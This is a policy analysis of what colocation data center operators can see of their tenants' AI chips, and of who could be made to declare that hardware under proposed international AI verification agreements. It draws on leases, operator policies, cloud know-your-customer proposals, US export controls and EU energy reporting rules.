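# What colocation operators know about their tenants' AI hardware, and who could declare it

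## How colocation works and why a declaration of AI hardware is difficult there

In colocation, the company that runs a data center, called the operator, rents space, power and cooling to other companies, called tenants, which install their own computers. *Activating the Colo Model*, from the law firm Morgan Lewis, says colocation appeals to tenants because they get a working facility faster and more cheaply than by building one, and because they keep control of their equipment.

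That arrangement complicates a family of proposed international agreements on AI. Under these proposals states would declare their AI hardware, meaning the specialized processors (AI chips) that train and run AI models, and other states would check the declaration. Somebody has to supply the entries. In a colocation building the operator often does not know which chips are inside, and the companies that do know may be several contracts away. (In US electricity regulation "co-location" has an unrelated meaning, a large load connected on a power plant's side of the point where the plant meets the grid, as in the federal definition that appears in Jones Day's *FERC Issues Anticipated Order on Data Center Co-Location in PJM Region*.)

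### A site in Denton, Texas

A former bitcoin mine in Denton now holds computing power equal to about 253,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that catalogs large AI data centers, puts the power draw of the computers at 262 megawatts and the capital cost at $9.9 billion. It worked from satellite images and company disclosures, and even the type of chip (Nvidia's B200) is an estimate. These are the parties at the site:

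- The landowner is the City of Denton. Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that is converting its sites to data centers, announced that the city council had enlarged its land lease from about 31 acres to about 78 and its access to power from 297 megawatts to 394.
- The building owner and the operator are both Core Scientific, according to Wang (2025), in *Summer weather delayed CoreWeave Denton site as company sheds $33B*, who relies on Wall Street Journal reporting. Its electricity comes from the city's utility, Denton Municipal Electric.
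- The tenant is CoreWeave, with 260 megawatts under contract. CoreWeave is a neocloud, a company that rents out access to AI chips, often from space in other companies' buildings.
- The hardware owner, in Epoch AI's entry, is CoreWeave again.
- The end user, the company that runs its programs on the chips, is "likely" OpenAI. It can do so remotely.

Four names therefore fill the six roles, but the list is uncertain. The state's construction record, the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024), lists the $635 million conversion of the mine as a project "on private land", which is hard to reconcile with a lease from the city.

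Ownership of the chips is a more serious uncertainty. CoreWeave (2025) announced a $2.6 billion loan to buy and maintain equipment for its contract with OpenAI, secured by substantially all the assets of a subsidiary, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VII. A sister company, number VIII, took out an $8.5 billion facility in March 2026, according to CoreWeave's quarterly report (2026). CoreWeave also leases some equipment, generally for two years with an option to buy. The 2025 announcement does not link the subsidiary to Denton, but the company named on a data center lease may not own the racks, so a law that binds "the owner" would have to reach the right company.

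Other sites combine the roles differently. At Lake Mariner in New York State, the developer TeraWulf holds its land on a 35-year ground lease from Somerset Operating Company, according to TipRanks' *TeraWulf enters long-term ground lease at Lake Mariner facility*. The tenant is Fluidstack, another AI cloud company. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025) reports that Google guarantees $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations to TeraWulf, a role that does not appear in the Denton list. The guarantee gives Google a strong financial interest in the site, though Google may not own or run anything there.

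SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had leased directly from TeraWulf at another site, so the tenant there is the AI developer rather than a neocloud. On the same day, TeraWulf disclosed that it would sell its 50.1% stake in a 168-megawatt site in Abernathy, Texas, a joint project with Fluidstack. A list of who fills each role can therefore go out of date even if the chips do not move.

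Outsiders cannot always identify the tenants. When the developer Hut 8 signed a 15-year lease worth at least $9.8 billion for an AI data center in Nueces County, Texas, it declined to name the tenant, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). The operator knows who its tenant is, but does not necessarily know much about the tenant's machines.

### What the landlord supplies

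How closely an operator deals with the machines depends a good deal on the lease. In retail colocation, the customer takes part of a rack, a whole rack, or a few racks. Rogers (2025), in *Retail vs wholesale*, describes the usual terms as a standard contract and a fixed fee, which the operator sets by the floor space and the maximum power the customer may draw. The fee includes electricity and cooling, and some operators also meter the power. Customers tend to buy more capacity than they need because exceeding the power limit can trip a breaker and shut down their equipment.

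Wholesale colocation ranges from roughly a dedicated, enclosed suite to entire buildings, on negotiated terms. Core Scientific's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2025 describes typical leases as lasting ten years or more and covering several megawatts to hundreds of megawatts per customer. They often include a "take-or-pay" clause, under which the tenant pays for its reserved power whether or not it uses it. Under a triple-net lease, the tenant pays nearly all running costs, including power, maintenance, taxes and insurance. Under a modified gross lease, the operator pays some of those costs and bills the tenant separately for power. Under both, according to the report, "Customers deploy and manage their own hardware."

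Digital Realty, a large operator, uses its own dividing line of one megawatt when it reports leasing to investors, and puts powered shells in a separate category. A powered shell is a finished building with a utility connection and little else. According to Rogers, the tenant installs the racks, the cooling and the electrical systems. *Between dirt and data centres*, by the Canadian law firm Miller Thomson, describes a landlord who also provides space, and sometimes equipment, for cooling. In both accounts, the tenant is responsible for the servers.

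In a powered shell, it can be unclear which company is the "operator". The law firm Miller Thomson describes two common arrangements. A hyperscale company (one of the largest cloud and internet firms) may lease the shell and run the data center itself, leaving the landlord with very little to operate. Or a colocation company may lease the shell, fit it out and sublet it to many customers, which makes the operator a tenant and its customers subtenants. The utility's customer may be the landlord or the tenant, depending on the deal and on provincial rules. A law that required "the data center operator" to declare AI hardware would apply to the hyperscale company in the first arrangement and the colocation company in the second.

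Lease drafters care who owns the machines, but for reasons unrelated to oversight. Miller Thomson's lawyers warn that a landlord's loan documents may need to exclude the tenant's computers from the collateral. Morgan Lewis recommends lien waivers and clear wording on ownership so that a tenant can retrieve its chips if the operator goes bankrupt. Because these clauses keep the hardware legally separate from the building, they give the operator a reason to record that it belongs to someone else, but less reason to record what kind of hardware it is.

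A large share of the world's computing sits in rented space. In Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*, hyperscale companies had 48% of world capacity at the end of 2025, other colocation had 20%, and companies' own premises had the remaining 32%. CRN's *Data Center Market Share Face-Off* splits the hyperscale share into 26 points owned and 22 points leased. Adding the leased part to other colocation gives 42%. (Synergy also has hyperscale companies owning "almost 60%" of their capacity, which would put the leased part nearer 20 points, so two-fifths is about as precise as the data allow.)

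The same sum was 32% in 2018, and the forecast for 2031 is 41%. Rented space is therefore likely to keep its share while more of it goes to a few very large tenants. That would help, since a building with one tenant is much easier to account for than one with fifty. These figures cover all data centers, so the share for AI chips alone could be higher or lower. By the end of March 2026, CoreWeave had committed to pay $40.7 billion on leases that had yet to begin, mainly for data centers and offices.

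### What a declaration is for

A declaration gives inspectors specific claims to test. A state lists its AI hardware, with the location and holder of each batch, and verifiers check whether the list is correct (what is on it is true) and complete (nothing is missing). Nuclear inspectors use the same terms for states' declarations of nuclear material. If the list puts 10,000 chips in a certain hall, an inspector can check that entry by going there and counting them. Checking completeness takes different work, because counting chips in that hall won't reveal a second hall that nobody listed.

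*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight of the detailed proposals and found a registry of chip locations in seven, including the one by Wasil and colleagues (2024). Under the paper's own scheme, authorities would track new chips from the factory onward, which is feasible because so few companies make them. Chips already in use are harder to track. Most would come under supervision through declarations made when a state joins the agreement, and authorities would then try to detect any that remained hidden. The opening declaration therefore matters a great deal for a hall full of chips that a tenant installed years earlier.

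*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would locate chips through mandatory reporting, supply-chain tracking, intelligence work and inspections without the host's prior agreement. The commentary rejects voluntary submission on the ground that rival states would each assume the other was hiding chips. The treaty would also prohibit concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. At Denton's ratio of about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, 16 draw about 17 kilowatts. Core Scientific reports that racks for AI increasingly need 50 kilowatts or more. About a third of one such rack would exceed the treaty's limit, so even a retail tenant with a single cabinet could have chips to declare.

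Whether retail colocation matters thus depends heavily on the threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. At the same ratio, that many chips would draw megawatts, so the tenants would mostly be wholesale. The paper divides verification into four tasks. Two concern declared uses of computing. Verifiers must confirm that AI models and their outputs were produced as claimed, and that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require. The other two concern undeclared uses. Verifiers must account for everything that known AI data centers are doing, and they must establish that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips.

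Their declarations describe how hardware is used, which goes a step beyond listing it, but the list has to come first because nobody can account for all the work a data center does without knowing how many chips are in it. Colocation also produces a case that falls between the last two tasks, in which a tenant has installed chips that appear on no list in a data center that everyone knows about. Inspectors could account for every declared cluster in the building and still miss those chips.

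Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, that states could not verify rules on data center computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. One scheme would put special-purpose verification hardware into data centers and build another data center that both sides trust to run the sensitive checks. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many separate sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, verification would also have to cover small data centers and the retail tenants that a threshold of thousands of chips would exempt.

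### Which company declares

It remains unclear who in a shared building would make the declaration. Baker and colleagues' summary defines "declared" as "self-reported" but does not specify whether the operator, the tenant or the owner does the reporting. Harack and colleagues describe a Prover, who tries to show compliance, and a Verifier, who judges the evidence, and both are states. That is natural for a treaty, but a state has to get its information about a rented hall from some company. Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly exclude legal and commercial frictions from their analysis.

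*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on checking a cluster's workloads by recording the data that enter and leave, gives a more specific answer. It defines the Prover as "an entity operating a computing cluster". At Denton that would presumably be CoreWeave, which runs the cluster, and not Core Scientific, which runs the building, though both industries use the word "operator". The method assumes that one Prover can answer for all the traffic in and out of the data center, which is reasonable for a single tenant but doubtful for a retail hall where customers buy their own outside connections. The paper does not cover undeclared hardware.

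The choice of company matters because different parties know different things about the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that, of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million (78%) could be traced to an owning company. Epoch AI had identified the facilities for only 15%. It had looked only for large sites, so a determined search would do better. Even so, an outsider can evidently learn who bought the chips much more easily than where they are. Colocation operators know the address and the tenant, but often don't know what chips the tenant has installed.

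Satellite images are unlikely to supply the missing information. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents, and an image of a building's roof does not show which tenant has which hardware. Documents and visits may work better. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checks that include tracing chips through export paperwork, visiting sites and directing video walkthroughs remotely, both for export enforcement and for future AI agreements. It groups its methods by whether they establish where a chip is, who uses it or what it is used for. In a colocation building, a different company may have the best information on each of these.

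An agreement therefore needs a declaring party, meaning a person or body that the law requires to declare the hardware and holds responsible if the declaration is false or incomplete. Which company in the building, or which state, should that be? And what evidence from leases, power contracts and import records could make up for what the operator doesn't know?

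## What an operator can and cannot see

An operator learns about its tenants' machines while preparing the room, taking in freight, guarding the doors, running cables and sometimes handling the equipment itself. Two published contracts cover much of this work. One is the license agreement that Equinix, a large retail operator, uses for US federal customers. The other is the wholesale lease in Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025), under which CoreWeave rents a building in Ellendale, North Dakota. Applied Digital, the developer, blacked out many passages before filing the lease.

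### Preparing the room

A tenant has to tell the operator something about its equipment before moving in, because the room must supply enough power, remove the heat and bear the weight. The Ellendale building has six halls, each of which covers about 40,000 square feet and can supply 25 megawatts to CoreWeave's equipment, or roughly 620 watts per square foot. The floors hold 500 pounds per square foot, and Applied Digital maintains the liquid cooling. An undated Equinix sheet for one of its sites lists a floor load of 80 pounds per square foot and 2.4 to 5.0 kilovolt-amperes per cabinet (roughly the same in kilowatts). A 50-kilowatt AI rack would need ten times the highest power listed for a cabinet there.

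Whoever designed the Ellendale halls knows that CoreWeave wanted them for dense computing, and the contracted power limits how many chips can run in them. The chips' make and model are harder to infer. The lease permits the tenant to install and operate "computer, switch and/or communications equipment", which would cover mail servers as well as an AI cluster.

Morgan Lewis notes that uptime and power terms can depend on the servers a tenant plans to use, so an operator may learn the server model during negotiations. But tenants who manage their own construction may want to limit the landlord's role in planning it for security reasons, according to Bishop and Kuschel (2026) in *Data Center Lease Considerations*.

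In retail colocation, the design request may reveal nothing. Four of the better cabinets on the Equinix sheet could power 16 H100-equivalents, the limit in the draft superintelligence treaty, and an order for four ordinary cabinets gives an operator no reason to think of AI.

### The loading dock

Retail operators control freight fairly closely. Under Equinix's *Inbound Shipments to an IBX* (an IBX is an Equinix data center), a customer should book each delivery a day ahead. The booking gives the carrier, the size and weight, the number of boxes or pallets, and the destination cage, but it does not have to give the contents. If the customer asks, Equinix will scan the packing list and send them the scan. Staff turn away large unbooked consignments, with an exception for up to five packages weighing no more than 60 pounds. An operator would therefore have a record that several tons of equipment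 went to a certain cage in a certain week. That record is useful to compare with a declaration, but it does not identify the equipment.

Staff may well see the machines, though. Equinix bans cardboard from the colocation space, so customers unpack in a designated area, and some pay Equinix to do it for them. Expedient, another retail operator, may inspect arriving shipments and record any visible serial numbers on equipment worth more than $1,000, a threshold that any AI server far exceeds. Equinix similarly "reserves the right to visually and/or physically inspect shipments". Neither company commits to recording every incoming serial number.

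Equinix is stricter about what goes out. Under its *Outbound Shipments from an IBX*, staff track everything that leaves through the lobby, and anything worth more than $1,000 that leaves through the dock. Customers must leave boxes unsealed until staff have recorded the serial numbers. These rules are presumably meant to prevent theft. So an operator may have better records of the machines that have left the building than of those still inside.

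Even a full list would identify only the servers, not the chips inside them. The manufacturer could use the serial number on a server's case to look up which chips it installed, but the operator can't tell from the case. If somebody has since swapped the boards, the manufacturer's records won't match what's inside.

The wholesale tenant has much more freedom to change its equipment. At Ellendale, CoreWeave needs no consent for "installations, repairs, maintenance, and removals of equipment" within its space, provided they are customary in the industry and do not harm the building or its systems. The published text of the lease does not require CoreWeave to report what it brings in or takes out. The site rules may require this, but Applied Digital left the schedule containing them out of the filing.

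### Doors and cameras

An operator usually knows who has been in the building. Equinix checks each visitor's government photo ID against a visitor list, and it also takes a biometric scan from regular contacts on their first visit in that role. A customer's list can include outside contractors. Frequent visits by one server maker's technicians would suggest that the customer uses that maker's machines.

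Operators know less about what happens inside a private cage. Equinix normally fits one camera inside, facing the door. The customer can order more cameras to cover the rows of equipment, or pay to have the standard one moved outside. With approval, a customer can also have Equinix remove its access devices and can run a separate system, though Equinix keeps "the right to enter the space in the event of an emergency". The smallest tenants, who rent single cabinets in a shared room, are the easiest to watch because cameras cover the aisles and Equinix manages any card-and-PIN lock. They are also the least likely to have many chips.

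At Ellendale, Applied Digital provides guards, keycards and video surveillance. It may "monitor, by closed circuit television or otherwise, all persons entering or leaving" the building. CoreWeave is entitled to enjoy its space "without hindrance from Landlord", subject to the lease and the access controls. There is no public information on how often the landlord's staff may enter the halls, or for what purposes. Applied Digital blacked out the clause headed "Access by Landlord" after its opening words, which refer to another unpublished schedule.

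Some wholesale tenants exclude the landlord almost completely. Bishop and Kuschel describe three ways to divide maintenance. In the first, the landlord maintains everything except the tenant's property. In the second, the landlord maintains the structure, building systems and common areas, and the tenant maintains its own premises. In the third, the tenant does nearly all the maintenance. Tenants often choose the third when they want to "prevent landlord access to the property after the shell is built". The landlord then stops learning about the building at about the time the chips arrive.

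### Cables and repairs

An operator can tell from the cables it installs which companies have connected their equipment. CoreWeave must order its links to telecom carriers, known as cross-connects, through Applied Digital, and the links must run through dedicated rooms in the building. CoreWeave buys the network service directly from the carriers. Equinix also installs cross-connects between customers, which could matter for a declaration. If two companies each had ten H100s in neighboring cages, both would be under a limit of 16, but a cross-connect between the cages would suggest that somebody was running all 20 as one cluster.

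An operator could learn more about the size of a cluster from the cables that join servers inside a single cage or hall, but the tenant is normally responsible for those. An operator also learns nothing about a link's traffic by installing it. Under its federal agreement, Equinix "does not manage nor monitor Customer's Equipment" and does not monitor cross-connects.

Hands-on work is an operator's best source of information about a tenant's hardware. Equinix offers a service called Smart Hands, in which its technicians uncrate and label a customer's machines, install cabling and take an inventory. An inventory of a cage contains much of what a declaration would need. But technicians do this work only if the customer orders it, and the agreement limits it to "visual and physical support of hardware", with no access to data.

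In a wholesale hall, the landlord's technicians mostly work on the building. Applied Digital maintains the power distribution units and liquid cooling that serve CoreWeave's halls, but has no duty to maintain CoreWeave's computers. Technicians who service the cooling could presumably count the racks and read their labels.

None of this establishes who owns the chips. Equinix's agreement treats equipment as the customer's if the customer has "provided, owned or controlled" it. The Ellendale lease also counts equipment installed to serve CoreWeave as the tenant's property, even when it is "actually owned by a third party". This simplification is sensible for the landlord's purposes (damage, insurance, removal at the end of the lease), but it means the contracts do not distinguish a machine the tenant owns from one that belongs to a leasing firm.

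### What stays hidden, and why

An operator that kept every record it could would have the address, the tenant's name, a limit on power, the weights of some deliveries, a list of visitors and perhaps the serial numbers of some servers. It would still have no reliable figure for the model and number of chips, and it would not know what programs they were running or for whom. The records would also go out of date. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, write that data centers swap servers constantly, often using short-term local contractors. Their subject is espionage and they give no figures, but if they are roughly right, a count taken in January could be quite wrong by June.

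Some of these gaps are technical. The chips are inside closed cases, under heat sinks or cooling plates, and the same model of server can ship with different chips. The operator has no login to the tenant's network, and tenants commonly encrypt their traffic, so tapping a cable would reveal little about the programs they run. Somebody would have to open the servers or query them from inside the network to learn more, and either requires the tenant's cooperation.

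Contracts create further gaps in what operators know and can disclose. Equinix makes the customer solely responsible for monitoring its own equipment and traffic, and Equinix's *Privacy Statement* says the company does not access or process the information on customers' machines "in any manner". Its federal agreement also bars each side from disclosing the other's confidential information, which includes technical and customer information, unless law or regulation requires it. A statute could therefore compel disclosure, but only of what Equinix has recorded. Outsiders can't tell whether the Ellendale lease has a similar exception, because Applied Digital blacked out the whole confidentiality clause.

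An operator cannot see its tenant's own customers, partly because of the contract and partly because of how the business works. An Equinix customer needs consent to sublicense its space, and Equinix can refuse for any reason. But a company that rents out its chips over the internet isn't handing over any space, so Equinix probably wouldn't learn about those users through this restriction. Under the Ellendale lease, by contrast, CoreWeave may bring in other companies to install their own computers in its halls "without the need for Landlord's consent".

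Operators also choose not to find out some things about their tenants' hardware. Nothing technical prevents Equinix from requiring a packing list with every delivery, and its rules already allow it to record serial numbers. Equinix describes its approach as a balance between security and customers' privacy, which customers no doubt want. But knowing little is also legally convenient. In the federal agreement, Equinix disclaims the role of data processor or controller under privacy law on the grounds that it has no access to customers' data. Another clause provides that merely placing equipment in the building "does not constitute disclosure of Customer's information to Equinix".

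These clauses concern data, so applying the same motive to hardware is an inference, but the incentive looks similar. An operator without an inventory cannot misreport one, and it bears less responsibility if a tenant turns out to have chips it should not have.

### Whether operators know more than they admit

A hall of liquid-cooled racks is easy to recognize, and the companies involved often announce what it is for. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces $3 Billion in Contracted Revenue for 10-Year HPC Data Center* (2025) describes more than 160 megawatts at Cipher Mining's site in Colorado City, Texas, as space for AI graphics processors. Fierce Network's *CoreWeave leases 250 MW from Applied Digital's AI factory in North Dakota* describes two other Ellendale leases as housing CoreWeave's AI and high-performance computing. An operator that signed such a deal could hardly claim not to know the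 general kind of hardware inside.

Operators can also get detailed information about a tenant's business when their rent depends on it. In March 2026, CoreWeave transferred its lease of another Ellendale building to its financing subsidiary, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII. The landlord, Applied Digital, wanted protection in case the subsidiary failed to pay. Applied Digital's *Unconditional Springing Guaranty of Payment and Performance* (2026) requires CoreWeave to notify the landlord if the subsidiary's contract with its own customer ends, or changes in a way that seriously harms the landlord's interests. The notice must include a detailed explanation and copies of the relevant agreements. A landlord with the bargaining power to get those documents could presumably also get a chip count if it had a reason to want one.

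For large wholesale halls, then, the objection is mostly right. If a government asked every operator which halls it had fitted out for racks above a certain power density, the resulting list would miss few big AI sites. Operators could identify these sites better than outsiders could. At Applied Digital's Ellendale campus, for example, the first facility, at 180 megawatts, is for cryptocurrency mining. Someone who knew only the campus's total power use could not separate the miners from the AI chips, but Applied Digital knows which buildings hold which hardware.

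The objection is much weaker when applied to the accuracy of a declaration's entries. A hall built for 25 megawatts may be full or half empty, and may contain one generation of chips or two. From the aisle, a liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting might look much the same as an AI cluster. In retail space, the operator may not know even the general kind of hardware, as with the four ordinary cabinets. An operator's honest guess about a hall would be a good reason to send an inspector, who would still need to count the hardware.

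### The cloud provider's view

A cloud provider knows more about its customers' hardware than a colocation operator does because it supplies the computers. It has purchase or lease papers for them, runs the network that manages them and replaces the parts that fail. It also bills by use, so it has to record which customer had which machines and for how long. A colocation operator's bills contain no such record. CoreWeave's base rent for each Ellendale hall is a rate per kilowatt multiplied by the hall's 25,000 kilowatts, however many chips CoreWeave installs. The electricity charge does vary with use, but it is based on power, not on chips.

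*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what cloud providers could report to a regulator. At a minimum, providers have billing information and can get basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this would probably be enough to develop ways of telling large-scale training from other work and measuring how much computing a job used. They think a provider would need direct access to the customer's code and data to check finer details, such as the data used in training.

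A cloud provider also doesn't know who its customers may be reselling the service to. But it can answer nearly every question about the hardware that a colocation operator can't.

The table lists what each party would typically know without special inquiries. The entries for operators are judgments based mainly on the Equinix and Applied Digital terms, and other contracts will differ.

| Fact needed for a declaration | Retail operator | Wholesale operator | Cloud provider, for its own machines |
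|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Yes, to the cage or cabinet | Yes, to the hall | Yes |
| Company renting the space | Yes | Yes, though it may be a financing subsidiary | Yes; often the provider itself |
| Whether AI chips are present | Not reliably in small deployments | Almost always in large halls | Yes |
| Owner of the chips | Rarely | Only if the tenant or a lender discloses it | Yes, from purchase or lease papers |
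| Chip model | Sometimes, from labels or hands-on work | Often a good guess | Yes |
| Number of chips | Only if the customer orders an inventory | An upper limit, from the hall's power | Yes |
| Serial numbers | Some, for whole servers | Rarely | Yes |
| Later swaps and removals | In part; departures better than arrivals | Only what guards or maintenance staff notice | Yes |
| Programs being run | No | No | Probably the type and amount of computing |
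| End user | Rarely | Only by special agreement | The direct customer, but not always the final user |

One company can belong in more than one column. Equinix's *IBX Policies* cover both ordinary colocation and a product called Managed AI Factory, and Equinix presumably knows far more about machines it manages. At Ellendale, CoreWeave knows what a cloud provider would know about its own servers. If it used its right to let other companies bring in their own computers, it would know roughly as little about those machines as a landlord does.

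The building's owner can be even further from the hardware. Under Equinix's *Turn Key Datacenter Lease* (2009), Equinix rents space in another company's data center at 350 East Cermak Road. If Equinix licensed cabinets there to its own customers, the building's owner would have been two contracts away from the customers' machines.

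## The case for making the operator declare

An operator may be the right company to hold responsible for declaring the chips in its building, even if it cannot count them itself. Tenants merge, sell their leases or transfer them to financing subsidiaries, but the halls keep the same address and grid connection, and usually the same operator, for years. An inspector who finds an error in a declaration needs a company to contact, and the operator of a large building is easy to find.

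In most leases the operator also supplies the power and guards the door. It can turn away a prospective tenant or end the lease of a tenant that breaks its terms. Heim and colleagues compare cloud companies to airlines, which governments require to keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding. An airline knows little about its passengers, but they all have to pass through its gate. The same reasoning applies fairly well to a data center.

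The best argument for making the operator declare is that it would reveal omissions. If only tenants had to declare, the list would not show that a tenant had filed nothing. An operator required to account for every hall and cage it had leased would have to list that tenant's space as occupied, and the missing hardware entry would be visible. In a building with fifty tenants, the operator's single return would also replace fifty separate ones.

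There are not many large data centers to cover. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, and only a minority of them held AI chips. Many more have opened since, but a regulator could still work through such a list. However, if researchers could not count the large sites to within a factor of three, regulators may not know the operators as well as the argument assumes.

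### A duty designed for cloud providers

The idea of using intermediaries in this way comes largely from proposals about cloud computing. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government apply "know your customer" rules to "compute providers". These rules come from banking, where they require banks to identify their clients and report suspicious activity.

The government would set a threshold in total computing operations, initially around the amount used to train a model such as GPT-4. Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert a customer's bill into operations and track the total, with warnings at perhaps 50% and 80% of the threshold. Before a customer crossed it, the provider would verify the company's registration, its directors and its beneficial owners (people who control the company or own at least 25% of it). It would also ask what the computing was for and, where relevant,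 who was subletting it. The provider would keep records, report customers that matched a government's high-risk profile, and refuse service where the rules required.

The next year, Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for providers. As "securers" they would protect AI models from theft, and as "record keepers" they would store information on customers and their usage. As "verifiers" they would check customers' identities and whether customers are doing what they reported, and as "enforcers" they would cut off customers who break the rules.

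Both papers focus mainly on cloud providers. Egan and Heim would leave room to add hardware suppliers and companies that use their own chips, but neither addition covers a colocation operator. That leaves open how much of the scheme would work for a company that owns no chips.

The identity checks would need little change. An operator already examines a tenant's finances before signing a ten-year lease, and none of the documents Egan and Heim list is specific to the cloud. But the operator would check only the tenant, not the customers who rent the tenant's chips remotely or, as the Ellendale lease allows, install their own computers.

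Record keeping would carry over with much poorer contents. Heim and colleagues rate the data that cloud providers hold by how easily a customer could falsify them. Billing data are very hard or impossible to falsify. Customers can fake much of the identity information, such as names and billing addresses. A colocation operator has the identity information and lacks the billing data, so it is left with the weaker evidence. (It would at least be checking a company that needs a physical hall, which is harder to fake than an online account.)

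The threshold in operations would not work, because an operator has no figure for chip-hours to convert. It could calculate a maximum from the power supply, but by that measure every large hall would exceed the threshold, whatever its tenant was doing. One of Ellendale's 25-megawatt halls, for example, could hold about 24,000 H100-equivalents at Denton's ratio, enough to repeat GPT-4's training in weeks.

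A colocation operator also couldn't fill most of the verifier's role. Heim and colleagues cite studies that identified types of computing from power draw alone, which an operator could measure. But they caution that this research mostly used programs the researchers had run themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator. In any case, a hardware declaration needs a count of the chips more than a guess at how they are used.

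An operator can still enforce the rules, but less precisely than a cloud provider, which can close one account or slow one job. The operator can cut the power to a cage or a hall, which stops everything in it, lawful or not. That is a strong threat against a tenant that refuses to file, but it is poorly suited to resolving a disputed entry.

### Export law gives operators a reason to ask

Operators have had legal reasons not to learn much about their tenants' equipment, but US export law increasingly gives them a reason to find out. *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*, a December 2025 advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, is addressed partly to operators that only host servers containing GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip. The firm warns that export controls apply to the hardware indefinitely, and that even an operator outside the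 United States may face liability if a tenant or subtenant brings restricted chips or sanctioned users into its building.

Its advice is that operators should know which GPUs they host, where the chips were made, who owns and uses them, and for what purposes. It suggests that, depending on the circumstances, they could:

- investigate everyone in the supply chain, including the owners behind each company;
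- collect certifications from exporters and intermediaries that they complied with the controls;
- have the tenant confirm the chips' export classification and the license or exception that covers them, and review the exporter's filing with the US government;
- put warranties, indemnities and a right of termination in the lease, preferably with the remaining rent falling due at once if the tenant breaks the law;
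- require customers to certify, and periodically recertify, that they are not developing advanced AI models or AI for military or surveillance use, with a right to audit them;
- check visitor logs, customers' requests and even their press statements for signs that the certifications are false.

An operator that did all this would know the owner's name, the users' names and the legal basis for the export, which is far more than the Equinix and Applied Digital contracts require. It still might not know how many chips the hall held. An export classification covers many models of chip, so a tenant could truthfully confirm it without revealing whether there were 500 chips or 5,000. An audit could establish the number if the audit clause covered the hardware.

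This is lawyers' advice to clients, and lawyers have reasons to describe the worst case. Greenberg Traurig acknowledges that the duty to obtain a license falls on the exporter or re-exporter, but operators still have a good deal to lose. The firm puts the civil penalty at about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and many violations do not require intent. For a $100 million shipment of chips, the maximum would be $200 million.

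Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) adds that companies can no longer rely on customers' certifications alone when circumstances suggest chips are being diverted. Several of the controls apply to a company that had "reason to know" of a violation, or was aware of "a high probability" of one. Bills before Congress would raise the maximum civil penalty to $1.2 million or four times the transaction's value, and reward whistleblowers.

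Such rules make it risky for an operator to avoid asking questions. But the answers would stay in the operator's files unless an official asked for them. A declaration law would require the operator to submit them.

### Europe's experience with energy returns

The European Union already requires operators to report on their tenants' equipment, though the purpose is energy efficiency. The parent directive refers to "owners and operators", but the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires the operator to file a yearly return for each site where the installed computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. The regulation defines a colocation customer as a company that "owns and manages" its equipment, so it has no separate category for a leasing firm or a lender's subsidiary.

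Some of the required figures depend on what tenants have installed. An operator may collect them through an anonymous internal reporting system if necessary. The table shows how the rules treat these figures and what changes the Commission proposed in two 2026 drafts.

| Data on tenants' equipment | 2024 regulation | 2026 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Server and storage capacity | Mandatory for new equipment. In the first two returns, an operator that could not get the data could state what share of the floor its figures covered | The same option with no time limit (March) |
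| Installed power of the equipment | Mandatory, but the load the building can support may stand in for it | No change (March) |
| Electricity the equipment uses | Mandatory, though operators could omit it from the first return for technical reasons | Measurement at the rack (July) |
| Data traffic | Mandatory | Deleted (March) |
| Tenants' names, and the models and numbers of their chips | Not requested | Not requested |

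Even a perfect return would provide little information about AI. The server figure is a performance score, which colocation operators may extrapolate from machines that make up at least 90% of the new servers' power demand. The score comes from tests of a server's central processors, according to *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention* (Dietrich, 2025). AI chips do most of the computing in an AI server, so a hall full of AI servers could have a modest score.

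Dietrich of the Uptime Institute, a data center advisory and certification company, wrote that most countries had not completed their reporting for 2023 by the end of January 2025, more than four months after the deadline. Twenty-one had not passed the necessary national laws, and three had not appointed the official representative whom operators needed in order to file.

Those were governments' failures, and a better-prepared scheme might avoid them. The problems with tenants are more relevant to AI chips. Dietrich reported that several of the largest cloud companies refused to give their data to either the database or their colocation operators, and told operators not to report on any building where they were the only tenant. One operator said that several of these companies and other business customers had rejected lease clauses requiring them to supply the data. Some tenants apparently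 believed that compliance was the operator's problem alone, which is understandable because the regulation names only the operator.

Equinix ordered its tenants to provide the figures, but it gave them the wrong definitions. It asked for servers' efficiency instead of their performance, and for the storage inside servers instead of in dedicated equipment. Another operator was thinking of sending tenants a general letter and hoping nobody would reply.

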